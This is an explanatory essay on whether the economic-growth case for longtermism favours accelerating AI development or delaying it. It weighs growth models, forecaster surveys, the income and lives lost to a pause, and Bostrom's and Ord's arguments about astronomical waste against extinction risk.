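# Does the growth case for longtermism favor accelerating AI development?

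## What is the growth case for longtermism, and why does AI divide its supporters?

Longtermism is the view that effects on people in the distant future matter greatly in deciding what to do now. If civilisation lasts even a few more centuries, far more people will be born than are alive today. Many longtermists work to prevent human extinction. Others think the best way to help future people is to make the economy grow faster, because gains in income compound, and a small improvement now becomes a very large one several generations later. The main statement of this growth case is *Stubborn Attachments*, a short 2018 book by the economist Tyler Cowen.

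Artificial intelligence has made the growth case harder to apply because it might raise growth more than any earlier technology, but it might also kill everyone. People who share Cowen's premises can therefore reach opposite conclusions about how fast to build it.

### Cowen's argument

Cowen begins with an old problem in economics. Nearly every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and many economists have doubted that anyone can weigh those gains and losses objectively. In a 2019 summary of the book for Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online magazine, he argues that the weighing is easy when differences in wealth are large, because life in a much richer society is better for virtually everyone in it. Denmark today, for example, is a better place to live than Denmark in 1930. He concludes that if much greater wealth is a real good, the choices to endorse are those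 that lead to it by raising the rate of sustainable growth.

He defines wealth more broadly than gross domestic product (GDP). The book's definition of "Wealth Plus", quoted in Schwarz (2019), also counts leisure time, household production and environmental amenities. A country that raised its output by working everyone to exhaustion would therefore gain much less in Wealth Plus than in GDP.

The next step in the argument is that small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in income. Suppose two countries start with an average income of $10,000, and one grows by 1% a year and the other by 2%. After 100 years, average income is about $27,000 in the slower country and $72,000 in the faster one, or 2.7 times as much. After 200 years, it is about $73,000 and $525,000, or more than seven times as much. The gap keeps widening at the same growth rates because each year's growth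 builds on a larger base. In Cowen's historical example, if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living.

A policy can also raise income at every later date without changing the growth rate, which economists call a level effect. A reform that lifts income by 10% once, in an economy growing at 2%, puts the country about five years ahead of where it would have been. Two centuries later it is still 10% richer, which is far short of seven times richer. A level effect still matters to a longtermist if it lasts, and Cowen thinks many do. In a 2018 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, he reasons that growth comes largely from new ideas and that societies with good institutions seldom lose the ideas they have. He is less sure of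 this than the book's confident tone might suggest. Asked for his weakest point, he names the fear that progress reverts to the mean, in which case the lasting benefits his argument depends on would fade.

All this matters only if later welfare counts. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a calculation reduces the weight of future welfare. At 5% a year, a benefit that arrives in 100 years counts for less than a hundredth of the same benefit today, and one that arrives in 500 years counts for about one forty-billionth. Cowen regards such results as absurd. He tells Wiblin that a nickel today could then outweigh saving the entire world some centuries from now. He also imagines astronauts who travel at close to the speed of light and return in the distant future, having aged only a little. He argues that nobody would think their welfare mattered less because their ship was fast. He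 objects to discounting well-being, not money, so he accepts that a firm can discount a cash flow 20 years away. His argument does not require a rate of exactly zero, only one low enough that a much better future can carry decisive weight in present choices.

Cowen then adds two constraints. The first is that nobody may violate absolute human rights for the sake of growth, though he says little about what these rights are and describes them as a placeholder. The second is that growth must be sustainable. Wiblin, who works at the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, asked him why he focuses on raising the growth rate rather than keeping it from falling to zero. Cowen replied that growth that ends in ruin fails the test of sustainability from the start. Early drafts of the book contained far more about the risk of extinction. His views on it didn't change, but he cut the material over several years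 because other authors had covered it.

He could cut it because he believes growth and safety usually go together. Poor societies get conquered or collapse in a drought, and a stagnant America would have less to spend on the science that might one day deflect an asteroid. But growth and safety sometimes conflict, and he admits in *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (Cato Unbound, 2019), a reply to the economist Eli Dourado, that the book offers no solution for those cases. He thought then that improving institutions would serve both aims in most of the cases that matter in practice, but AI may well be an exception.

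### How long the future lasts

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (Riedener 2021) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk, which refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and so does not strictly require the survivors to be human. A war or depression that sets the world back by 50 years is not an existential catastrophe, because the world could still recover.

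Risks of this kind are often easier to analyze as a hazard rate, the probability per year that a catastrophe (or, for an individual, death) occurs. Small hazard rates add up over time, so a constant rate of 0.1% a year gives about a 10% chance of catastrophe within a century and about 63% within a thousand years.

Cowen takes this arithmetic seriously, and his growth case depends on it more than it first appears. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Tyler Cowen* episode, he argues that even an unlikely disaster will happen given enough time, and he gives civilisation 700 or 800 years at best. The growth rate has a large effect on how well people will ever live over that span, but very little over millions of years, because almost everyone would live after rapid growth had ended, provided that humanity survived that long. According to a Foresight Institute summary of one of his talks, Cowen accepts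 that existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long time scales, and his model works best for people with shorter ones in mind.

His estimates vary, however. In the interview with Wiblin he put the chance of a collapse into violent poverty within a thousand years at 10% or more. If the risk is constant and comes to exactly 10% over a thousand years, civilisation's expected lifetime is about 9,500 years, more than ten times the podcast figure. Cowen also accepts that maximising growth would be the wrong guide if civilisation is likely to end soon, because growth would have no time to compound. So the growth case is strongest if the future lasts some centuries, and someone who expects a much longer one has to put more weight on survival.

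### What AI changes

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It might bring explosive growth, in which world output grows many times faster than it does today, often defined as 30% a year or more. At that rate an economy doubles in less than three years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

The case for taking such rates seriously rests on how new ideas drive growth. In models like those in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, income per person rises in the long run because researchers find new ideas. Research consists of many tasks, and machines gradually take over some of them. The stock of ideas then settles into a growth rate of (g_S + g_C) / (1 − φ), where g_S is the growth rate of the number of researchers, g_C is the boost from continuing automation, and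 φ measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. The number of researchers limits growth because it cannot grow faster than the population forever. If AI could do every research task, that limit would disappear. Machines would replace researchers in the equation, and the economy could use its own output to build more of them. More machines would find more ideas, which would raise output and allow still more machines to be built. If φ is above zero, the model then produces a growth explosion. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones says that a computer program that does research needs no years of schooling, and its owners can "spin up a million instances of it".

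Jones does not claim that this will happen. The explosion requires machines to do all research tasks, and if they can do only most of them, the remaining tasks may limit growth. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for some 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Perhaps each of those inventions only kept growth from slowing down, and AI will be the next to do so. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible. Still, AI can matter to the growth case without an explosion. The optimistic illustration in the SIEPR article is growth of 10% a year, which would multiply incomes more than 50-fold in 40 years.

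### Hurry, or take care

Someone who accepts Cowen's premises can now argue for accelerating AI development because later welfare counts in full, growth compounds, and AI offers the largest growth gain available. On this view, each year without AI leaves the whole world poorer than it had to be. A policy that cut growth by one percentage point would horrify a reader of *Stubborn Attachments*, and holding back AI might forgo several points.

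Cowen takes this side too. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) concludes that "we should take the plunge," but his reasons have little to do with compounding. He argues that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology, just as nobody could when printing began, so every specific forecast, including doom, deserves little confidence. He adds that the quiet decades of the recent past are ending whatever anyone does about AI, that AI can help against other existential risks, and that waiting might give China the lead. He also supports work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and has funded some of it. His verdict on AI rests mostly on judgements about prediction and geopolitics, which a reader could reject while still accepting everything in the book.

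The same premises can also support the opposite conclusion, that we should be cautious. If growth is valuable because it enriches all later years, extinction is the worst thing that can happen to growth, since it eliminates those years. The blog Applied Divinity Studies made this argument against Cowen in a post that he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Moral Foundations of Progress* (2021). On this account, growth eventually brings civilisation to a saturation point, and faster growth only brings it there sooner. The post follows Bostrom in holding that arriving late is a very small loss compared with never arriving. Believing that a long future is unlikely does little to weaken the argument. Suppose someone assigns a 99% chance to civilisation lasting 700 years and a 1% chance to it lasting a million. The short future then contributes about 700 years to the expected total, and the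 long one contributes 10,000.

Some of what Cowen says elsewhere also supports caution. In Cato Unbound he considers a double-or-nothing bet on the whole galaxy, with a 51% chance of winning. The expected result is 1.02 galaxies, so a person who maximised expected value would accept the bet each time it was offered, until the galaxy was gone. Cowen advises against accepting because he thinks the harm of extinction deserves special weight. He also says that his arguments apply best to the range of outcomes that current growth trajectories make possible. A technology that might lift growth to 30% a year or end the species lies well outside that range, so it is doubtful that the book's advice applies to AI without further argument.

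The further argument has to specify four things. The first is the loss from delay, whether through a pause, which halts some AI development for a time, or a slowdown, which reduces its speed. This loss includes forgone income and the deaths that AI-assisted medicine might have prevented. The second is the size of the extinction risk, which is the most that delay could remove. The third is how far delay reduces that risk. A year's delay may be very valuable if researchers use it to learn how to control AI systems, but if they learn nothing, it only postpones both the danger and the benefits. Delay is worthwhile when the fall in the probability of extinction, multiplied by the value that extinction would destroy, exceeds the loss from waiting. The fourth is whose welfare counts, which affects both sides of that comparison. For someone who counts only people alive today, extinction destroys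 the rest of some eight billion lives, and delay uses up part of each. For someone who also counts everyone who might ever be born, the loss from extinction is vastly larger, while a year's wait uses up only a small part of a very long future.

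## What would a year's delay cost people living this century?

The loss from delay depends first on how much AI would add to growth. Estimates range from under a tenth of a percentage point a year to almost 30 points or more. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about the jobs that machines can't yet do.

### Small gains and explosive ones

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on growth, made by the economist Daron Acemoglu in 2024, is now out of date. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts his result at less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over ten years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes his method as combining evidence on which tasks AI can help with and estimates of how much money it saves on them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes the midpoint of his GDP estimates as a total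 increase of 1.25% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also in 2024, questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. A calculation like Acemoglu's counts savings on existing work but leaves out AI that discovers drugs or designs better chips. His also started from what AI could do by 2024, which was much less than it can do now.

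Tom Davidson in 2021 and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in 2023 explored whether AI could cause explosive growth. The research group Epoch AI followed with GATE, a model of AI automation, in 2025. According to Jones and Tonetti, explosive growth is possible in all this work because AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Simple arithmetic shows why that assumption matters so much. If machines do every task, yearly output is B × K, where K is the stock of machines and B is what a unit of machinery produces in a year. Suppose people invest 20% of output and 5% of the machines wear out each year, the rates that Jones and Tonetti use. The stock then grows at a yearly rate of 0.2 × B − 0.05. B is 0.4 at their starting ratio of output to capital, so the stock grows by 3% a year. If better technology raises B to 1.75, the stock grows by 30% a year. If the machines also do the research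 that raises B, growth can explode, as in Jones's model of research.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti accept this argument for a fully automated economy, but their reply concerns one in which machines do nearly everything. They treat production as a chain of tasks, where a shortage of one holds back the rest. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and a limited supply of any one keeps total output finite even if the supply of the others is unlimited.

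If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so at σ = 0.5 infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the work a person could do remotely on a computer makes up a third of GDP. At their preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in that work would raise output by just under a fifth. At σ = 0.75 it would more than triple output, so the result depends heavily on σ, which nobody can observe directly.

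The assumption that nothing else changes also matters, because it means the replaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, those jobs would produce 50% more, and the total gain would be nearly 80%. That scenario is optimistic, since few lawyers would make good electricians, but it suggests that the 20% estimate is too low once people have had time to retrain.

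The history of computing is evidence for weak links, though. Computers have become far cheaper since the 1980s and are now everywhere, yet Jones finds that the share of American GDP spent on computers and IT has stayed at roughly 2% to 3%. If computing could easily replace other things, that share should have risen sharply as the price fell.

The long-run growth rate depends on whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti suggest a few that might, such as running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If 5% of tasks always need people, infinite automation of the other 95% multiplies output about 3.6 times at σ = 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

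They also simulate the path from here. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. (No real economy can have infinite income, so some limit outside the model would stop this.)

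These numbers come from a March 2026 draft and are shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how much work each industry had automated, a step they call heroic. In their main estimate for private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

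Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement over growth to weak links. Still, both economists and AI optimists expect explosive growth if machines take over every task fast enough. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti by the blogger Bayesian Investor, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because the blogger expects automation to come sooner. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Davidson and several co-authors argued in 2026 that explosive growth is possible even with bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

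Weak links may also slow AI's benefits without reducing its dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that large gains require machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, whereas someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help a criminal hack the financial system long before it could run a hospital. If he is right, the first years of delay would sacrifice less growth than models of explosive growth imply, while the risk that delay might reduce is no smaller.

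### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). They answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected American GDP to grow at about 2.5% a year, while most official and private forecasts were closer to 2%.

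On average, these economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, almost the same as the AI experts' 62%. Even in the moderate scenario, AI can complete coding tasks that would take a person five days. But the economists expected the economy to respond slowly, because factories and firms took decades to get much out of electricity and the personal computer, and because power plants and data centres take years to build. Some also expected an ageing population and trade wars to cancel part of the gain.

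The economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms all software engineers by 2030 and robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for 2050 was growth of 3.5%, with a typical range from 1% to 7%. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the AI experts' median for the same scenario as 5.3%. The economists' 3.5% is hard to reconcile with the scenario. An economy where machines do nearly all factory work and can run companies has few bottlenecks left, and those seem unlikely to keep holding back growth for two decades.

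Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect faster growth than most economists do. They think AI's abilities are already growing explosively, yet they call economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a baseline. People in the industry predict much faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on 10% to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30% or more. They add that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in a scenario labeled "extreme".

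*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), a column in The Korea Times, argues that AI will do little for care work, construction or hospitality. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise output by only 20%, a large one-time gain but not a boom.

### What a delay does to income

How much the world would lose from a pause in AI development became a pressing question in September 2026, when Amodei publicly argued that AI companies needed more time to build safeguards. Yet published estimates of the lost growth are hard to find. Guthmann (2026) asked that month, in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, how much benefit the world would lose per unit of time, and said he hadn't seen great analysis of it.

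Most of the available numbers concern investment and share prices. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reports that, by some estimates, AI spending accounts for about half of American GDP growth, so a sudden stop would hurt. But the consultancy Capital Economics thinks a retreat in AI investment would probably not cause a recession if demand for AI services held up, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). A slump would be painful but temporary, while the growth case is about the longer-lasting loss from having useful AI later than was possible.

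Suppose income grows at rate g0 until AI arrives at date T, and at a faster rate g1 afterwards. By a later date t, the logarithm of income has risen by g0 × T + g1 × (t − T). If AI arrives d years late, the logarithm has risen by only g0 × (T + d) + g1 × (t − T − d). The difference is (g1 − g0) × d, so the delay lowers income at t by a fraction of 1 − exp(−(g1 − g0)d).

In Jones's thought experiment, AI raises growth from 2% to 10%. The difference is 0.08, so a one-year delay lowers income by 7.7% at every later date while fast growth lasts. The table applies the same formula to the other forecasts, with 2% as the growth rate without AI.

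| Growth with AI | Whose figure | Income lost after a 1-year delay | Income lost after a 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | Acemoglu in 2024 (upper limit) | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 2.5% | Median economist, Forecasting Research Institute | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 3.5% | The same economists, rapid AI progress | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| 4.5% | Middle of the range in Moll and Imas | 2.5% | 11.8% |
| 10% | Thought experiment in Jones | 7.7% | 33% |
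| 30% | Explosive growth | 24% | 75% |

The economists' figures include factors unrelated to AI that slow growth, so the second and third rows may understate what AI adds.

A small chance of very fast growth can account for most of the expected loss. Someone who gives a 90% chance to growth of 2.5% and a 10% chance to growth of 10% should expect a year's delay to cost about 1.2% of income. Well over half of that comes from the faster-growth case.

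American GDP per person is about $90,000. After 25 years of 10% growth it would be about $1.1 million, or about $1.01 million if that growth began a year late. That 7.7% loss is more than $80,000 per person in a single year, but it falls on people who would still be about 11 times as rich as Americans today. Without AI, 2% growth would bring them to about $148,000. The delayed economy would reach each level of income about ten months late.

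How long the loss lasts depends on how the fast growth ends. At any date, an economy delayed by a year is missing the extra growth that AI would have delivered over the past year. If AI's contribution to growth fades after a few decades, the delayed economy gradually catches up. If income hits a ceiling, both economies reach it and the gap closes completely. In a growth explosion, the gap widens for as long as growth accelerates. The loss becomes permanent if something like a war ends the boom on the same date with or without the delay, because the delayed economy then never gets its last year of fast growth.

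The delay d can also be shorter than the pause that causes it. Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) assumes that a pause would slow progress in AI's capabilities by a factor of five without stopping it. A year of such a pause sets AI back by about ten months, and the loss in Jones's case falls from 7.7% to 6.2%. Firms would also keep finding uses for the models they already had. If slow adoption holds growth back, as many of the surveyed economists believe, a year without better models might reduce growth very little at first. But Bayesian Investor also assumes that regulators would slow some harmless work by mistake, and the formula leaves out that loss.

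### A trillion dollars for a tenth of a point

Even a small loss of growth adds up when many people share it. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (April 2026), economist Matt Clancy worked out the value of raising American growth per person from 2% to 2.1% for one year. Clancy works at the Abundance and Growth Fund, part of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

An extra 0.1% of $90,000 is $90. This is a level effect, so people keep getting the $90 each year after growth returns to normal. The average American is about 40 and has perhaps 25 years of work left, and $90 a year for 340 million people comes to $765 billion over that time. Clancy then adds the gain in health. American life expectancy has tended to rise by about 0.1 years each year, so a year of 5% faster progress would add another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. The US government's lowest value for a year of life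 is $282,000, which makes those days worth $1,410 per person and $479 billion in all. The total for income and health is about $1.2 trillion, and a fuller model that discounts later benefits and includes people not yet born gives the same figure.

Clancy did not apply the result to AI, but in June 2026 Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, used it to argue against pausing AI. If a tenth of a point for one year is worth over a trillion dollars to one country, holding back a technology that might add several points looks very expensive. Rob Wiblin objected that this argument counts the long-run benefits of progress but not the long-run harms.

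Krier's use of the number is partly fair. A pause is roughly the reverse of a growth bump, and Clancy's method estimates large losses from it. On Moll and Imas's forecast, a year's delay would cost each American about $2,200 a year, or $19 trillion nationwide over 25 years. In Jones's 10% case, the loss would be about $59 trillion, nearly twice America's yearly output. But Clancy stipulates that many people share the gains, and the gains from AI may not be widely shared. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected the richest 10% of Americans to own 80% of the nation's wealth by 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

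Wiblin's objection is the more serious problem. Americans have about 40 years of life left on average. At Clancy's own figure of $282,000 per year of life, the remaining lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $3,800 trillion, so each percentage point of extinction risk costs them about $38 trillion. That is twice the income lost through a year's delay on Moll and Imas's forecast. On that forecast, a delay would therefore break even if it reduced extinction risk by half a percentage point, without counting foreigners or future generations. In Jones's case, it would have to reduce the risk by about one and a half points.

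Clancy had already met this problem in his work on faster science. If progress brings forward the year in which criminals can engineer a pandemic, the harm can cancel the gain from having the science sooner. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Ord 2024) makes the point more generally, showing that the value of speeding up progress is extremely sensitive to how humanity ends. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, by Matthew Barnett, complains instead that people who worry about extinction refuse to judge AI with the ordinary tools of policy analysis. In this case those tools can be made to include extinction, and they count it as a very large loss.

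### Lives

A delay would lose lives as well as income, because people will die while they wait for better medicine. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts total deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Only the deaths that AI would have prevented can be attributed to the delay.

Bostrom, whose hopes for medicine are about as high as anyone's, imagines treatments that keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Among eight billion people, that would leave about 5.6 million deaths a year and prevent roughly nine in ten of today's, so a year's delay would mean about 56 million more deaths. Nobody knows what share of deaths AI could eventually prevent. If it were a quarter, a year's delay would mean about 15 million more deaths, and if it were one in twenty, about three million.

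New treatments also take time to reach patients. In Bostrom's simplest model, death rates drop as soon as someone successfully launches a superintelligent AI. In practice, doctors would have to test the treatments, and a trial of a drug against ageing may take years because people age slowly. Companies would then have to make the drugs and get them to poor countries as well as rich ones.

Suppose AI would find the treatments in 2035 and they took another ten years to reach patients. Nobody who dies before 2045 would live longer if AI came on time. A year's delay would move the treatments' arrival to 2046, and the people who die because of it would be those the treatments would have saved in 2045. The lag therefore changes who dies because of the delay, but it does not by itself change how many. The same holds if the treatments spread gradually, because each patient still gets them a year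 later. The number falls if trials are the bottleneck, because if hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test, another year without better AI may delay treatment for very few patients.

Counting deaths can also mislead because saving a life may add 60 years to it or only six months. Clancy's approach avoids this by counting years of life. Suppose AI tripled the pace of medical progress, so that American life expectancy rose by 0.3 years each year instead of 0.1. The average American would then lose 0.2 years, or about ten weeks of life, from a year's delay. At $282,000 a year, those weeks are worth about $56,000, almost exactly the income that person would lose over 25 years on Moll and Imas's forecast. Together the two losses come to about $38 trillion for the United States, so a year's delay would now have to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point to be worth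 it to Americans alive today.

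## How much does a year's delay matter over a very long future?

On the figures above, a year's delay would have to cut extinction risk by about one percentage point to be worth it to Americans alive today. If we count everyone who might ever be born, the required cut is many orders of magnitude smaller, because the loss from delay grows greatly but the loss from extinction grows by an even larger factor.

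### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom made both halves of this argument long before modern AI. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with the stars now burning, whose energy nobody uses. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people who enjoy their lives. Any energy the stars release before humanity settles space is permanently lost.

He estimates the waste for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10¹³ stars by his count. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. Assuming lives of about a century, each century of delay means 10²³ people never live, or more than ten trillion for every second. His larger estimate assumes that people are simulated on computers instead of having biological bodies. The computers around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a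 second, and simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds. Across the supercluster, that comes to 10³⁸ lives a century, or roughly 10²⁹ a second.

Nobody has built anything like these computers, and the larger figure matters only if simulated people would be conscious. But even with the smaller figure, the case for speed seems overwhelming. Anyone who adds up welfare across people without discounting future welfare should apparently value a technology that brings settlement forward by one second more than almost any charity. Bostrom adds that the same reasoning applies to non-utilitarians who value friendship, noble character or beauty, as long as they think more of these is better and it doesn't matter when they occur.

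Bostrom then argues that extinction would eliminate all those future lives, whereas a delay would eliminate only the ones that would have fitted into the time lost. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

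Suppose the settled future would last a billion years and every year of it would be equally good. A year's delay then loses a billionth of the total, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds a hundredth of the total, or 10 million years. The longest delay worth accepting for that gain is usually more than 10 million years, because a delay loses nothing if humanity dies out anyway. If the chance of survival rises from p to p + 0.01, that limit is 0.01/(p + 0.01) of the future. This is 10 million years if survival was already 99% likely, and nearly 20 million if it was 50% likely.

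The number of lives per second cancels out of the calculation because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction. Bostrom's two estimates of this number are 15 orders of magnitude apart, but the gap doesn't affect the result. The length of the future does affect it, as the table shows for a world where survival is already close to certain.

| Length of the future | Cut in risk that pays for a one-year delay | Delay that one percentage point pays for |
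|---|---|---|
| 700 years | 0.14 points | 7 years |
| 10,000 years | 0.01 points | 100 years |
| 1 million years | 0.0001 points | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 0.0000001 points | 10 million years |

The top row uses the lower of the two figures Cowen gave on the podcast. The earlier example, which added a 1% chance of a million years, falls near the second row. So a reader who finds talk of galaxies absurd can still accept most of Bostrom's conclusion, though a delay that must reduce risk by 0.14 points to be worthwhile has to meet a substantial requirement, unlike one that needs to reduce it by only 0.0000001 points.

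Bostrom reaches a different conclusion for people who hold a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. For them, extinction in 2003 would have cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. He compares this disaster to the toll of poverty and disease, and thinks preventing it deserves great effort but need not come before everything else. However, some people alive today might live to see space settled if medicine can halt ageing, and he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%. Extinction would destroy that chance, but so would slow progress, because people would die of old age first. Someone with this view therefore has to weigh speed against safety, whereas a utilitarian who counts all possible people should choose safety whenever the two conflict.

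All this assumes that a catastrophe leaves the galaxies empty, and Matthew Barnett objects that AI systems which replaced humanity might settle them instead.

### Three galaxies a year

Bostrom's argument depends only on the future being very long, so he never had to measure how fast the opportunity shrinks. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated the rate from cosmology in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). The expansion of space is accelerating, so light sent today could never reach some galaxies. The region we can still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and holds about 20 billion galaxies. After adjusting for the expansion of space, its radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the fraction of the volume lost each year is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion.

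Each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or thousands of stars every second. Ord thinks the proportion lost matters more. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and it would take some 50 million years to lose 1%. The loss becomes large only on the scale of a billion years, when about a fifth of the galaxies would be out of reach. After roughly 150 billion years, we could reach only the 55 galaxies of our own group, which gravity holds together.

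The break-even risk reduction, the fall in extinction probability that offsets the loss from a delay, is therefore about one in 5 billion for a one-year delay and one in 500 million for a ten-year delay. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save 200 million galaxies in expectation, while a year's delay would lose three. Ord points out that a year's delay would also break even if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or improved what people did on arrival by the same proportion.

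A slower fleet can reach fewer galaxies, but the share it loses with each year of delay is almost the same at any speed above 2% of the speed of light. This result does depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord says that this isn't settled science, and that without acceleration the analysis would have to be redone.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) had already reached a similar number by a cruder route in *Astronomical waste*, a blog post that shares Bostrom's title. He argued that because the universe is more than 10 billion years old, its accessible value is unlikely to be shrinking by more than one part in 10 billion a year. Ord's figure is twice that, so Christiano's limit was a little too low, but the difference hardly matters here. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) uses the number to argue against urgency. He grants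 that the sight of receding galaxies might push humanity towards "a grand strategy of haste", but replies that the relative loss is too slow to justify one.

This does not show that delay is a good idea. If a pause let a careless developer take the lead and raised extinction risk by one in a million, the harm would be 5,000 times the cosmic loss from a year's delay, and the pause would be a mistake. That loss is so small that almost any lasting effect of delay on risk, in either direction, will outweigh it.

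Most of what we do now probably won't have effects lasting millions of years. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord explains that extinction is different because it could happen in our own time, nobody could recover from it, and people could prevent it. It is still uncertain whether a particular delay would prevent it.

### When progress brings the end forward

Bostrom's lives-per-second figure implicitly assumes that a civilisation that settles space a second earlier doesn't also end a second earlier. If it did, it would gain no extra time there. Ord examines this possibility in his 2024 essay on the value of progress.

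He imagines a burst of progress that leaves humanity a year ahead in everything, including science, technology, culture and moral norms. Afterwards progress continues at its old pace, so the world stays a year ahead. On a graph of quality of life over time, the whole curve moves one year to the left. If the curve slopes upwards, people at each later date are better off than they would have been. This is the usual economic case for progress, but it leaves out what happens when the curve ends.

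To illustrate the problem, suppose the quality of life over five successive years is 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90, and humanity then dies out. Had humanity survived a sixth year, the quality of life that year would have been 100.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 230 |
| One year ahead, same end date | 20 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 320 |
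| One year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 20 | 40 | 70 | 90 | – | 220 |

If the end date is fixed, humanity skips a year worth 10 and gains one worth 100, so the total rises by 90. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity skips the year worth 10 without gaining another. Each remaining year is then better than the same year in the original history, but the total falls by 10. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

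His longer chapter derives the general result. If v₀ is today's yearly value and v₁ is the yearly value in the final year, moving progress forward by a short time d changes the total by about (v₁ − v₀) × d if the end date is fixed, and by about −v₀ × d if the end also comes earlier by d. Neither result depends on what happens in between or on how long the future lasts, except that a longer future may reach a higher v₁.

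The value of progress depends on what eventually ends humanity. Faster progress wouldn't change the end date if the cause were the sun burning out, an asteroid or a supervolcano. But a war fought with some future weapon would come sooner if the weapon were developed sooner. Ord also puts resource exhaustion and the slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence in this second group.

Ord doesn't say which sort of ending is more likely. If q is the probability of a fixed end date, being a year ahead is good on average when q is greater than v₀/v₁. In the table the sixth year is ten times as good as the first, so the probability only has to exceed 10%. Ord mentions this as a promising way to rescue the case for progress. If humanity's last years are likely to be vastly better than the present, someone who expects a self-inflicted end can still favour faster progress.

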